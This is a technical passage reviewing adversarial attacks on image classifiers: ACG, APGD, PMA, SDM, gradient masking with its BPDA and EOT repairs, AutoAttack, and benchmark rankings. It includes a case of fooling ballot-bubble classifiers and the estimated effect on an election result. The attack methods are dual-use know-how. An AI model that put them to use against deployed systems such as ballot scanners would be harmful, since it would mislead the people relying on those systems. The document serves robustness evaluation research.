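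But other differences between the datasets could produce the same pattern. The ImageNet tests use larger pictures and a smaller ε, and only one of the ten ImageNet models is a wide residual network. Within CIFAR-100, where the number of classes is constant, architecture seems to matter. ACG led by about 0.6 points on each of the two transformers and by an average of 0.37 points on the six wide residual networks.

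### A lead that depends on the loss

On ImageNet, ACG's average lead over APGD grows from 0.57 points with the margin loss to 1.05 with the DLR loss, almost entirely because APGD is weaker with DLR. Average robust accuracy across the ten models is 0.46 points higher under APGD with DLR than with the margin loss, while under ACG it is only 0.03 points lower.

A fair comparison would let each attack use the loss that suits it. For APGD on these ImageNet models, that is the margin loss, so the lead of 0.57 points is the fairer measure. The larger lead reflects DLR's effect on APGD more than the effect of the conjugate direction. The original finding on DLR, with ACG ahead on 64 of 64 models, may therefore be less of an improvement on 63 of 64 than it appears.

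### The models on which APGD won

With the margin loss, APGD won on three models, all by Bai and colleagues. It beat the better of the other two attacks by 0.90 points on the first CIFAR-100 model, 0.36 on the CIFAR-10 model, and 0.01, or one image, on the second CIFAR-100 model. With DLR, APGD still won on the first two models, but ReACG won on the third by 0.24 points.

Results from another group suggest that the CIFAR-10 model is unusual in a way that makes any ranking of attacks on it unstable. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as broken if any attack broke it. The resulting robust accuracy was 0.99 percentage points below AutoAttack's on the model by Bai and colleagues, while the difference was at most 0.18 points on the other nine.

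So different attacks break noticeably different images on this model, which fits the earlier finding that ReACG broke some that APGD had missed.

### Untargeted ACG beside targeted APGD

Both studies use untargeted APGD, which allows a clean comparison of search directions but doesn't show APGD at its strongest. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version for AutoAttack.

Results for two models can be roughly compared across papers. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with the ACG figures converted from published success rates.

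| Attack | Loss | Iterations per image | Ding and colleagues | Carmon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, five runs | DLR | 500 | 50.26% | 60.64% |
| ACG, five runs | Margin | 500 | 44.23% | 59.97% |
| APGD, nine targets | Targeted DLR | 900 | 41.74% | 59.54% |

ACG closes about 70% of the gap between untargeted and targeted APGD on the first model and about 60% on the second. It does this without target classes and with 500 iterations, compared with 900 for targeted APGD. Four more runs would bring ACG to 900 iterations and could plausibly close the remaining gap of 43 images on Carmon and colleagues' model. The gap of 249 images on Ding and colleagues' model looks harder to close with restarts.

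ACG's largest lead in the 2022 study, 6.10 points on Ding and colleagues' model, was over an attack that missed more than 800 of the images that targeted APGD breaks. Someone who already used targeted APGD would not have measured a lower robust accuracy by switching to five runs of untargeted ACG.

Targeting also matters more than the search direction on typical models, as far as the published results can be compared. Croce and Hein tested both versions of APGD on 24 CIFAR-10 models at this limit, and the targeted attack lowered robust accuracy by a median of 2.75 points more than the untargeted one. Switching from APGD to ACG usually lowered it by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Some of the targeted attack's advantage may come from its larger budget, and the two comparisons share only some of their models.

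None of this makes ACG a worse search method, since its direction could be combined with a targeted loss and might then beat targeted APGD. The experiments show only that ACG is stronger than APGD when both attacks are untargeted, use the same loss and run for the same number of iterations.

### Putting ACG into AutoAttack

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) also tests ACG as part of AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. Replacing APGD on cross-entropy with ACG changed the results on eight models by at most 0.32 percentage points.

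Such a small effect is not surprising, because the set still included targeted APGD and two attacks of other kinds, and ACG could only help by breaking an image that all three had missed. There are few such images. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeted APGD alone left Carmon and colleagues' model with 59.54% accuracy, and the full AutoAttack left it with 59.53%, so the other three attacks together broke only one more image out of 10,000. On Ding and colleagues' model, they broke 30 more.

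An attack can thus be clearly better than the one it replaces and still hardly change the final measurement. The substitution could also make results worse on randomised defences, unless the replacement matches cross-entropy's good results there.

### What another group's numbers add

ACG's inventors ran both of the large comparisons, and they had more reason to tune their own attack carefully than to tune APGD. For example, ReACG's checkpoints came from a search over five CIFAR-10 networks, while APGD kept its settings from 2020. Xie and colleagues compare their own attack with ACG in an appendix, but not in their main tables. Tests of ReACG by outside groups are hard to find.

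Xie and colleagues' main results provide a check on the APGD half of the comparison. They ran APGD with the margin loss for 100 steps on 18 of the CIFAR models in the 2024 study, and their robust accuracies are within 0.14 points of Yamamura and colleagues' on every model and within 0.07 on 16 of them. ACG's lead therefore didn't come from a badly run version of APGD.

That agreement also makes it reasonable to compare the two papers' results. Xie and colleagues propose the probability margin loss, which is the leading wrong class's probability minus the correct class's probability. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cross-entropy gives the third-highest logit 13.5% of the weight it gives the leading wrong class, while the probability margin gives it about 6%. Under the probability margin, the third-highest logit's weight falls to zero as the leading wrong class catches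 up with the correct one, so the attack concentrates on the class it is about to reach.

Their full method, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), takes PGD's sign steps and uses neither momentum nor past gradients. It uses only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, and their difference for the rest. In each stage, the step size falls smoothly from 2ε to almost zero.

The next table shows the average published robust accuracies over 17 CIFAR models that both papers tested, excluding the model by Bai and colleagues. Every attack except AutoAttack ran once for 100 iterations.

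| Attack | Results from | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, margin | Yamamura and colleagues | 54.12% |
| APGD, margin | Xie and colleagues | 54.11% |
| ACG, margin | Yamamura and colleagues | 53.77% |
| APGD, probability margin | Xie and colleagues | 53.73% |
| ReACG, margin | Yamamura and colleagues | 53.67% |
| ReACG, DLR | Yamamura and colleagues | 53.54% |
| PMA | Xie and colleagues | 53.07% |
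| AutoAttack | Xie and colleagues | 52.97% |

Changing only APGD's loss to the probability margin lowers the average by 0.38 points, and keeping the margin loss but changing the direction to ACG's lowers it by 0.35. The two changes have nearly the same effect on these models, and the new loss is easier to add to existing code.

PMA does better still, leaving a lower robust accuracy than ReACG on all 17 models by at least 0.28 points, whichever of its two losses ReACG used. It came within 0.10 points of AutoAttack on average, although Xie and colleagues put AutoAttack's budget at 4,900 steps. These comparisons are across papers, with different starting points, but the gaps between PMA and ReACG are twice as large as the biggest disagreement over APGD's results.

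PMA beat APGD using a plain sign step with a suitable loss and step sizes, which suggests that an attack doesn't need a more elaborate search direction to outperform APGD. ACG might gain from the same loss, because its formula doesn't depend on which loss is used.

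## When gradient attacks overstate robustness

APGD and ACG usually differ by less than one percentage point. But on some models, all of these attacks can overstate robustness by tens of points, and a better search method doesn't help because the problem is the gradient itself.

FGSM, PGD, APGD and ACG all compute their steps from the gradient, so none of them moves if the gradient is exactly zero at the starting point. APGD has no previous move to add, and halving its step size changes nothing. ACG's search direction is also zero. If the gradient is nonzero but misleading, a better optimiser only follows the wrong direction more efficiently.

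Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of them completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on it, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

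### How a defence hides the gradient

Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, which Athalye and colleagues call gradient shattering. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32/255 before the network receives it. A value of 14/255 and any value close to it become 0, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero there. But raising the value to 17/255 would change the network's input from 0 to 32/255. An attack with ε = 8/255 is allowed to make that change, but the zero gradient doesn't show which direction to move the pixel. Numerical errors can also shatter gradients, as when cross-entropy rounds to zero on large logits, and so can smooth functions whose gradients lead only to poor local maxima.

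Other defences randomly change the image or the network on every pass, so the gradient from one pass comes from a different version of the model than the next pass uses.

Very deep computation can also make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend, for example, repeatedly uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Differentiating through all these steps is like differentiating through an extremely deep network. If each of 100 layers halves the gradient, less than one part in 10^30 of it reaches the image.

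### Repairing the gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for defences that include a step without a useful derivative. The forward pass runs the defence unchanged, while the backward pass replaces that step with a similar function that has a useful derivative. In the rounding example, the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If the network's gradient at the rounded value is positive, PGD raises the pixel value. After two steps of 2/255, the pixel reaches 18/255, which rounds to 32/255.

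BPDA uses the replacement only in the backward pass. Using it in both passes would attack a different model, and in the BPDA paper's tests this was useless against one defence and far less effective against another. BPDA often needs more iterations because its gradients are approximate.

They also used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The backward pass replaces the kth digit with x − k/10, or with 0 if that is negative. (Rounding these numbers up recovers the code. The published formula rounds them down, which would give only zeros.)

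The remedy for random defences is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random passes at the same point. Suppose one component of the gradient is 1 on average but varies with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation is normally distributed, one pass gives the correct sign 58% of the time, while an average over 20 passes gives it 81% of the time. Averaging over 20 passes also takes 20 times as many gradient evaluations, so 100 iterations need 2,000.

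For four defences, the table compares the accuracy their developers reported with the accuracy after Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient. The perturbation limits differ between rows.

| Defence | Problem | Repair | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | No useful derivative | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
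| Image quilting and similar changes | Both | BPDA and EOT | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Very deep computation | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing and padding as a defense, dismissed a stronger attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of those choices at each step.

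Combining a masking defence with adversarial training can make a model weaker than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA lowered it to 30%, well below the 47% of Mądry and colleagues' network. The attack used in training was probably too weak to teach the network to resist a strong one.

Another repair changes the variable that the attack searches over. If a defence moves each image onto a set of "natural" images, the attack can search within that set. The defence should leave those images unchanged, so the attack doesn't need to differentiate through it. This worked in principle against Defense-GAN, a defence of this type for MNIST. In practice, Defense-GAN's imperfect search altered the images anyway, and a separate BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of images.

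### Signs that the attack has failed

An evaluator can often detect gradient masking without knowing its cause. The simplest check is to set ε to the whole input range, 255/255 under an l∞ limit. The feasible region then contains every valid image, including images the model assigns to other classes, so the true robust accuracy is zero. Any higher result means the attack has missed adversarial examples.

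A white-box attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that uses no gradients or one that transfers examples made on another model, since a white-box attacker has all the same information and more. However, transferred examples reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67%, while its developers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.

Other warning signs are that FGSM beats PGD, that a much larger ε hardly increases the success rate, and that random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points. They warn that these signs may not cover every case of masking. The signs also don't always indicate a fault in the model. On the cybersecurity classifiers mentioned earlier, FGSM beat PGD only because PGD's step size was too small.

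### Ballot classifiers without a defence

*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports gradient masking in models that had no defence. The models classify small scans of ballot bubbles as marked or blank. The table gives the robust accuracy of two networks with the same ResNet-20 design. One learned only from clearly filled and blank bubbles, while the other also learned from artificial marks close to the borderline. MI-FGSM is the momentum attack by Dong and colleagues.

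| Attack | Loss | Borderline marks, ε = 4/255 | Borderline marks, ε = 255/255 | Clear marks only, ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy | 72.1% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | 16.6% | 16.6% | 100.0% |
| MI-FGSM | Cross-entropy | 16.6% | 16.6% | 100.0% |
| APGD | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.4% | 100.0% |
| APGD | Margin | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Several results are warning signs that the attacks overstate robustness. Every iterative attack on cross-entropy left accuracy above zero at ε = 255/255. PGD's result was the same at every ε tested, and APGD became weaker as ε increased. On the network trained only on clear marks, FGSM succeeded on every image, while the iterative attacks succeeded on none.

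The cause was saturation. For one borderline mark, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a lead of almost 98, and the gradient was exactly zero. For a similar mark with a lead of about 37, the gradient was tiny but not zero. Both results agree with Barron and colleagues' calculation that the whole gradient becomes zero once the lead passes about 88.

But saturation doesn't explain FGSM's success. On the network trained on clear marks, the gradient was zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles the study checked. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, so it should have failed there too. A random start or a difference in numerical precision might explain the result, but the study doesn't discuss this discrepancy.

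To fix APGD, the researchers started with the DLR loss. Its denominator needs the third-highest logit, but these models have only two logits, so they kept only the numerator, which is the margin loss. With this loss, APGD reduced the accuracy of all six model types to 0% at 255/255, on both training sets.

The ResNet-20 trained on clear marks still resisted repaired APGD at small ε, staying at 100% for ε = 8/255 and 92.1% for ε = 32/255. Masking had hidden the larger ε at which this network fails.

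Even a modest overestimate of robustness can matter. The researchers considered a two-candidate race with a two-point margin, in which 12% of voters make no choice. Under their assumptions about how voters handle rejected ballots, an attack with a 10% success rate would make the losing candidate win by half a point, so a robust accuracy of 90% would not protect the result.

### AutoAttack

An evaluator who tries only one attack may happen to choose one that fails on the model. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack:

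- **APGD on cross-entropy** makes one run of 100 iterations. Its loss is the most effective of the APGD losses against randomised defences.
- **Targeted APGD** makes nine runs on the targeted DLR loss, which still works when large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within ε. It uses gradients of the logits and treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point. AutoAttack runs it against nine target classes.
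- **Square Attack** changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is fairer than reporting only the best attack's result, because attacks with similar success rates often break different images.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack using 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Some of the original papers had tested only a subset of the images, so small differences mean little, but gaps of 30 points must come from weak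 attacks in the original evaluations.

The next table gives the model on which each part fell furthest behind the best of the four. All three models are for CIFAR-10.

| Part | Model | Accuracy it left | Best part left | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 points |
| Targeted APGD | Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 points |
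| FAB | Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | Chan and colleagues | 71.43% | 0.53% | 70.9 points |

Targeted APGD is the most reliable of the four attacks, but the model by Xiao and colleagues shows why it is not enough on its own. That defence makes the classifier's output discontinuous, so gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. FAB broke no images, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%. Combining all four attacks lowered it to 18.50%, because the gradient attacks broke 194 images that Square Attack had missed.

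The same results show how well Square Attack reveals when a gradient attack overstates robustness. Of the 28 CIFAR-10 models listed with l∞ limits, nine had robust accuracy more than 10 points higher under APGD on cross-entropy than under AutoAttack. Square Attack beat APGD on seven of those nine and on none of the other 19. The two it missed were defences by Kim and Wang and by Wang and Zhang, where APGD overstated robustness by 22 and 30 points. On these models, Square Attack beating APGD is therefore strong evidence that APGD overstates robustness, but failing to beat it doesn't prove that APGD is reliable.

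The check is harder to interpret on MNIST, where Square Attack beat APGD with the cross-entropy loss on all nine models, sometimes by less than a percentage point. A small win there may only mean that random search suits the dataset.

In three of their nine tests of randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged APGD's gradient over 20 passes and evaluated each change in Square Attack by its average effect over 20 passes. They left FAB out of these three tests because it stops so close to the boundary that a slight random variation can undo its success. The other six tests used models in which randomness has little influence, so they ran the attacks, including FAB, without averaging. Measured robustness was lower than the published figure in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven. For one defence, it was 26.3% instead of 52.8%.

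Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test. Against a defence with a non-differentiable step, three of its four attacks may fail together, because the standard version doesn't construct a differentiable replacement for that step. Athalye and colleagues argue that every evaluation should include an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

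### Reinforcement learning: robustness or masking?

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. During training, the model picks a class and receives a reward if it is right. Half the time it picks at random according to its output probabilities, and otherwise it picks any class with equal chance. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under an l2 PGD attack with ε = 7.0, compared with 5.00% for ordinary training.

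An ε of 7.0 is 14 times the usual l2 limit for CIFAR-10. It allows every pixel value to change by about 32/255 at once. It is suspicious in itself for a network without adversarial training to keep over half its accuracy under such a limit.

The paper's other results show that the attack failed. The table includes the largest l2 change each attack could make. For instance, any adversarial example within an l∞ limit of 8/255 is also within an l2 limit of 2.0.

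| Attack | Largest l2 change | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ PGD, ε = 8/255 | 1.74 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| l2 PGD, ε = 2.0 | 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| l∞ PGD, ε = 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| l2 PGD, ε = 3.5 | 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| l2 PGD, ε = 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Examples from the ordinary network, ε = 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.81% | 8.29% |

At an l2 limit of 3.5, the true robust accuracy of the reinforcement-learning network is at most 4.18%, because l∞ PGD found adversarial examples within that distance for all the other images. The l2 attack left accuracy at 65.52%, an overestimate of at least 61 points. At a limit of 7.0, adversarial examples made for the ordinary network reduced accuracy to 8.29%, so changes that fool the reinforcement-learning network existed there too. In both cases, gradient masking kept the l2 attack from finding them.

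The l2 attack was also too weak on the ordinary network, where it left 14.26% accuracy at a limit for which the true accuracy is at most 0.29%. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy at ε = 7.0, or 67.61% with pretraining. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the architecture's smoother representations, but given the other results, it seems more likely that the attack failed.

They did find a difference in the gradients. During PGD, the cosine between successive gradients was around 0.8 for the ordinary network and fell to about −0.2 for the one trained by reinforcement learning, whose gradients were also smaller. They argue that l∞ PGD avoids the problem because the sign function discards the gradient's size. But their l2 attack also discards it, by dividing the gradient by its length, so the unstable direction is a better explanation than the small size. The negative cosine could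 also come from steps that were too long and kept overshooting. Tests with smaller steps could check this.

The paper's theoretical bounds don't establish robustness either, because they only limit how much one PGD run can raise the loss, given the gradients along its path. Another attack can take a different path, and an adversarial example made on another model can be used without running a gradient attack on this one.

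AutoAttack's results support the same conclusion. Under APGD on cross-entropy, accuracy was 16.71% for models trained with reinforcement learning and 15.42% for those trained ordinarily. The paper doesn't state which distance AutoAttack used, and these numbers are close to those for l∞ PGD at 8/255, so comparing them directly with the 55.77% under l2 PGD could be misleading. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning alone doesn't remove adversarial examples and only makes them harder to find. They still see a practical benefit because many evaluations rely on PGD, but that reliance also means the method could produce false reports of robustness.

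Their combination of reinforcement learning with adversarial training has better evidence. On CIFAR-10, it kept 30.88% accuracy on examples copied from the ordinary network, while adversarial training alone kept 9.53%. Masking the gradient would not explain this advantage. The lowest accuracies in the AutoAttack results were 32.41% and 19.55%, respectively.

On harder datasets, the advantage shrinks to about one percentage point. The corresponding AutoAttack figures were 15.14% and 13.95% on CIFAR-100, and 8.94% and 8.08% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Reinforcement learning also ran for 2,000 epochs, and ordinary training for 100. If the adversarially trained versions followed the same schedules, some of the improvement on CIFAR-10 may come from the longer training.

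## How the attacks rank in shared benchmarks

The public benchmark AttackBench ranks attacks by running them against the same set of models. RobustBench, another public benchmark relevant to the strength of these attacks, uses a fixed attack to rank models instead.

### RobustBench: one attack, many models

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model and lists its clean accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture and any extra training data. The main CIFAR-10 list uses an l∞ limit of 8/255. RobustBench also distributes many of the models as a library, which is why many tests of attacks, including both ACG studies, use the same networks.

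RobustBench's rules require that a model's gradients with respect to the input are generally nonzero, that its output is the same on every pass for the same input, and that it runs no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many of the defences that mask gradients. Comparisons of attacks on RobustBench models therefore leave out the kinds of model on which gradient attacks fail worst, and the small gaps between APGD and ACG were measured on networks whose gradients are mostly usable by an attack.

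AutoAttack can still overstate the robustness of a model that meets the rules, and its software flags models that show signs of this. RobustBench invites outside researchers to test models, especially flagged ones, with adaptive attacks so that it can list the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy. These tests also protect against defences tuned specifically to resist AutoAttack.

The leaderboard does not measure which attack is strongest. APGD is prominent there because it makes up two of AutoAttack's four parts, but Croce and Hein designed both AutoAttack and APGD, and the leaderboard does not test their choice of attacks against alternatives.

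### AttackBench: many attacks, nine models

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and from the attacks' own authors. Of these implementations, 33 work under an l∞ limit. The researchers ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection of 35 on four ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 models are an undefended network, a network with a certified defence, two adversarially trained networks, and the defence by Xiao and colleagues, which has discontinuous output.

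AttackBench enforces its limit of 2,000 passes per image by wrapping the model in code that counts them. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found at any point. This helps implementations of PGD that return their last point, which may be worse than an earlier one.

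For each image, the benchmark records the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. From these distances it draws a curve of robust accuracy against ε. It draws another curve for an imaginary best attack, which gets the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. The optimality score compares the areas under the two curves:

score = (B − A) / (B − A_best)

A is the area under the attack's curve, and A_best is the area under the best curve. Both areas are measured from ε = 0 to ε₀, the limit at which the best attack breaks every image. B is clean accuracy multiplied by ε₀, the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded on a correctly classified image. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that breaks nothing scores 0%.

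In a made-up example, a model classifies four images correctly. The table gives the smallest successful change to each image, in units of 1/255.

| Image | Best of all attacks | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Score | 100% | 75% | 83% |
| Robust accuracy at 7/255 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In this example, ε₀ is 8/255 and B is 8. The area under a curve equals the average distance, with any distance above 8 counted as 8. The area is 5 for the best attack, 5.75 for attack 1 and 5.5 for attack 2, so attack 1 scores 2.25/3 and attack 2 scores 2.5/3.

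Attack 2 has the higher score, but at ε = 7/255 the model still classifies twice as many images correctly under attack 2 as under attack 1, which matches the best result at that limit. An evaluator who only needs robust accuracy at one ε could therefore choose the wrong attack by following the ranking.

### What the score means for fixed-ε attacks

FGSM, PGD and APGD require ε as an input, so AttackBench searches for the smallest ε at which each of them succeeds. Under an l∞ limit, the search starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that works and one that doesn't, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between them. If the smallest ε that works on an image is 5/255, the first six values tried are 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 6/255 and 5/255.

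With ten trials, an iterative attack gets roughly 100 iterations in each. This is close to APGD's usual run length, but the results don't show how well an attack uses 1,000 iterations at a single ε or how much it gains from restarts. The upper limit ε₀ depends on the hardest image, so some of the score can come from values of ε far above 8/255.

Even so, averaging over ε is useful because an attack that works only at 8/255, where many researchers tune their attacks, would score badly.

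The next table gives average l∞ scores over the five CIFAR-10 models. Where several libraries offer an attack, it shows the highest and lowest averages, leaving out Torchattacks' failed run of APGD.

| Attack | Highest average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62.9% (all five libraries) | 62.9% |
| BIM | 94.6% (Foolbox) | – |
| PGD | 93.2% (AdvLib) | 88.2% (ART) |
| APGD | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART) |
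| Targeted APGD | 97.6% (original code) | 96.8% (AdvLib) |

ACG is not among the 20 attacks, so AttackBench offers no independent check on its lead over APGD.

APGD's lead of about three points over BIM supports Croce and Hein's case for it, and favouritism is less likely here because AttackBench's developers did not invent APGD. The lead varies by model. AdvLib's APGD beats its PGD by 13.9 points on Xiao and colleagues' model but by only 0.3 on one of the adversarially trained networks, and it trails PGD by 3.4 on the certified network. On ImageNet, Foolbox's BIM, the simpler attack, scores slightly higher than AdvLib's APGD (98.0% against 97.0%).

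Targeted and untargeted APGD have almost identical average scores, although the targeted version was clearly stronger in Croce and Hein's tests. One likely reason is that AttackBench gives both the same maximum number of passes, while Croce and Hein gave the targeted attack almost twice as many iterations. The difference also varies by model, with targeted APGD leading by 1.4 points on the newest adversarially trained network, from 2023, and trailing by 2.8 on the older one. On ImageNet, AdvLib's targeted APGD has the highest l∞ score, at 99.2%.

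Cinà and colleagues observe that none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, and conclude that shrinking the step during a run helps. This fits the results for APGD, but the comparison doesn't isolate the step size, because the attacks differ in many other ways. The high scores of BIM and PGD suggest that a fixed step often lowers the score by only a few points.

A score near 100% also means only that no other attack in the benchmark did much better. AttackBench excludes attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, which was much stronger than targeted APGD on Xiao and colleagues' model. APGD's score of 93.2% on that model puts it close to the best gradient attack, but the model may be much less robust than even the best gradient attack suggests.

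### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench runs each implementation with its default settings, so differences between libraries partly reflect those defaults.

ART's version of APGD makes five runs from different starting points, while the original code and AdvLib make one. In AttackBench, five runs of 100 iterations use 1,000 passes at a single trial value of ε, so the budget can run out after two of the ten trials, before the search reaches the smaller values. ART's low score is therefore a poor guide to its strength at 8/255. Restarts normally strengthen an attack at a fixed ε, so they might help there.

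In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) quote the best-known figure for this problem, a drop from 90.9% to 26% between two versions of APGD on CIFAR-10. They don't mention that it applies to the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Under l∞, the distance that matters for comparing these four attacks, the drop is from 97.5% to 77.5%.

The gap is even larger on ImageNet, where AdvLib's APGD scores 97.0% under l∞ and Croce and Hein's original code scores only 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses DLR. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 58 points. The original code with cross-entropy scores slightly higher than AdvLib with DLR on the CIFAR-10 models, and three of the four ImageNet models are adversarially trained networks, on which the two losses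 usually give similar results. A fault in how the original code ran on ImageNet would be a simpler explanation, although they do not report one.

Torchattacks' APGD never computed a gradient in the main CIFAR-10 test, which ran attacks on batches of 128 images. When Cinà and colleagues ran attacks on one image at a time, it did about as well as the original code, at around 98.5%. The fault therefore lies in how the library and the benchmark handle batches, not in APGD's search method.

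The failed run also shows a problem with the scores. It succeeded on only 5.2% of images on the undefended network, about as many as that network would be expected to misclassify without an attack. By the published formula, its score should be close to zero, but the paper lists 66.0%. Its average score over the five models is 61.3%, almost the same as FGSM's. Scores for attacks that rarely succeed therefore seem unreliable, so the ranking is best read alongside the success rates.

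Running time also depends on the software. AdvLib's APGD took 264 seconds on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and the original code took 712, even though both used close to 1,000 forward passes. Only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own ε, which suits AttackBench's search. AdvLib should lose that advantage in an ordinary test at a single ε.

### SDM

The inventors of newer attacks mostly run the comparisons themselves. Liu and colleagues published Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) as a preprint in May 2026. SDM takes fixed-size sign steps like PGD but changes its loss several times during a run.

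The attack begins by lowering the probability of the correct class. It then goes through four more stages, numbered 2 to 5. Until the attack succeeds, the loss in stage n is

(p_w − p_c) / (p_w − p_(n) + 10^−10)

Here p_c is the probability of the correct class, p_w is the probability of the most probable wrong class, and p_(n) is the nth-highest probability. The numerator is the probability margin that Xie and colleagues used in 2024. In stage 2, p_(2) equals p_w as long as the correct class has the highest probability. The denominator is then a tiny constant, so the loss is the probability margin multiplied by 10^10. This factor doesn't change a sign step.

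SDM's first two stages therefore closely resemble Xie and colleagues' PMA, which also starts with a single probability and then moves to the difference. Liu and colleagues do not include PMA among their main baselines, so their results don't show how much the later stages add.

In stages 3 to 5, the loss can also rise when p_(n) falls. Liu and colleagues argue that this raises the probability of the leading wrong class. But if only the third-highest logit falls, softmax raises the probabilities of all the other classes by the same factor, so the leading wrong class gets no closer to overtaking the correct one. The extra stages may still help by moving the search to a different point.

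The main l∞ test used eight networks per dataset, combining two network designs with four kinds of adversarial training. PGD, SDM and Carlini and Wagner's margin-loss attack (C&W) each ran for 500 iterations at ε = 8/255. APGD ran ten times for 50 iterations each. The table averages the success rates that Liu and colleagues report for each dataset. Mini-ImageNet is a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet.

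| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.3% | 72.8% | 74.4% |
| APGD | 51.0% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| C&W | 53.8% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| SDM | 55.4% | 77.5% | 79.7% |

SDM leads APGD by 4.3 points on average, but this overstates what SDM contributes. APGD's results stay close to PGD's, which suggests that APGD was using cross-entropy, and its runs were again short. C&W beats APGD in 21 of the 24 cases. SDM's average lead over C&W is 1.8 points, which is still large compared with ACG's usual lead over APGD.

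SDM's speed is more impressive. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 20 iterations of SDM succeeded on 58.34% of images, while 500 iterations of APGD succeeded on 57.28%. Running SDM for 500 iterations instead of 20 raised its success rate by less than half a percentage point. But Liu and colleagues chose SDM's number of steps per stage partly based on results from this network, so the comparison may slightly favor SDM.

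In their table, APGD had a higher success rate than SDM in 12 of the 24 combinations of dataset, distance and limit, all at large limits. This contradicts their statement that SDM was the strongest attack at every ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, for example, APGD reached 92.93% and SDM 92.63%. The gaps are small because both attacks succeed on nearly every image at such limits. SDM was ahead at the usual 8/255.

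SDM's average lead over APGD shrank to 1.2 points on six ImageNet models, tested with 100 iterations and ε = 8/255 (twice the usual limit). C&W was weaker than APGD on five of the six models, so the margin loss was not always the better choice.

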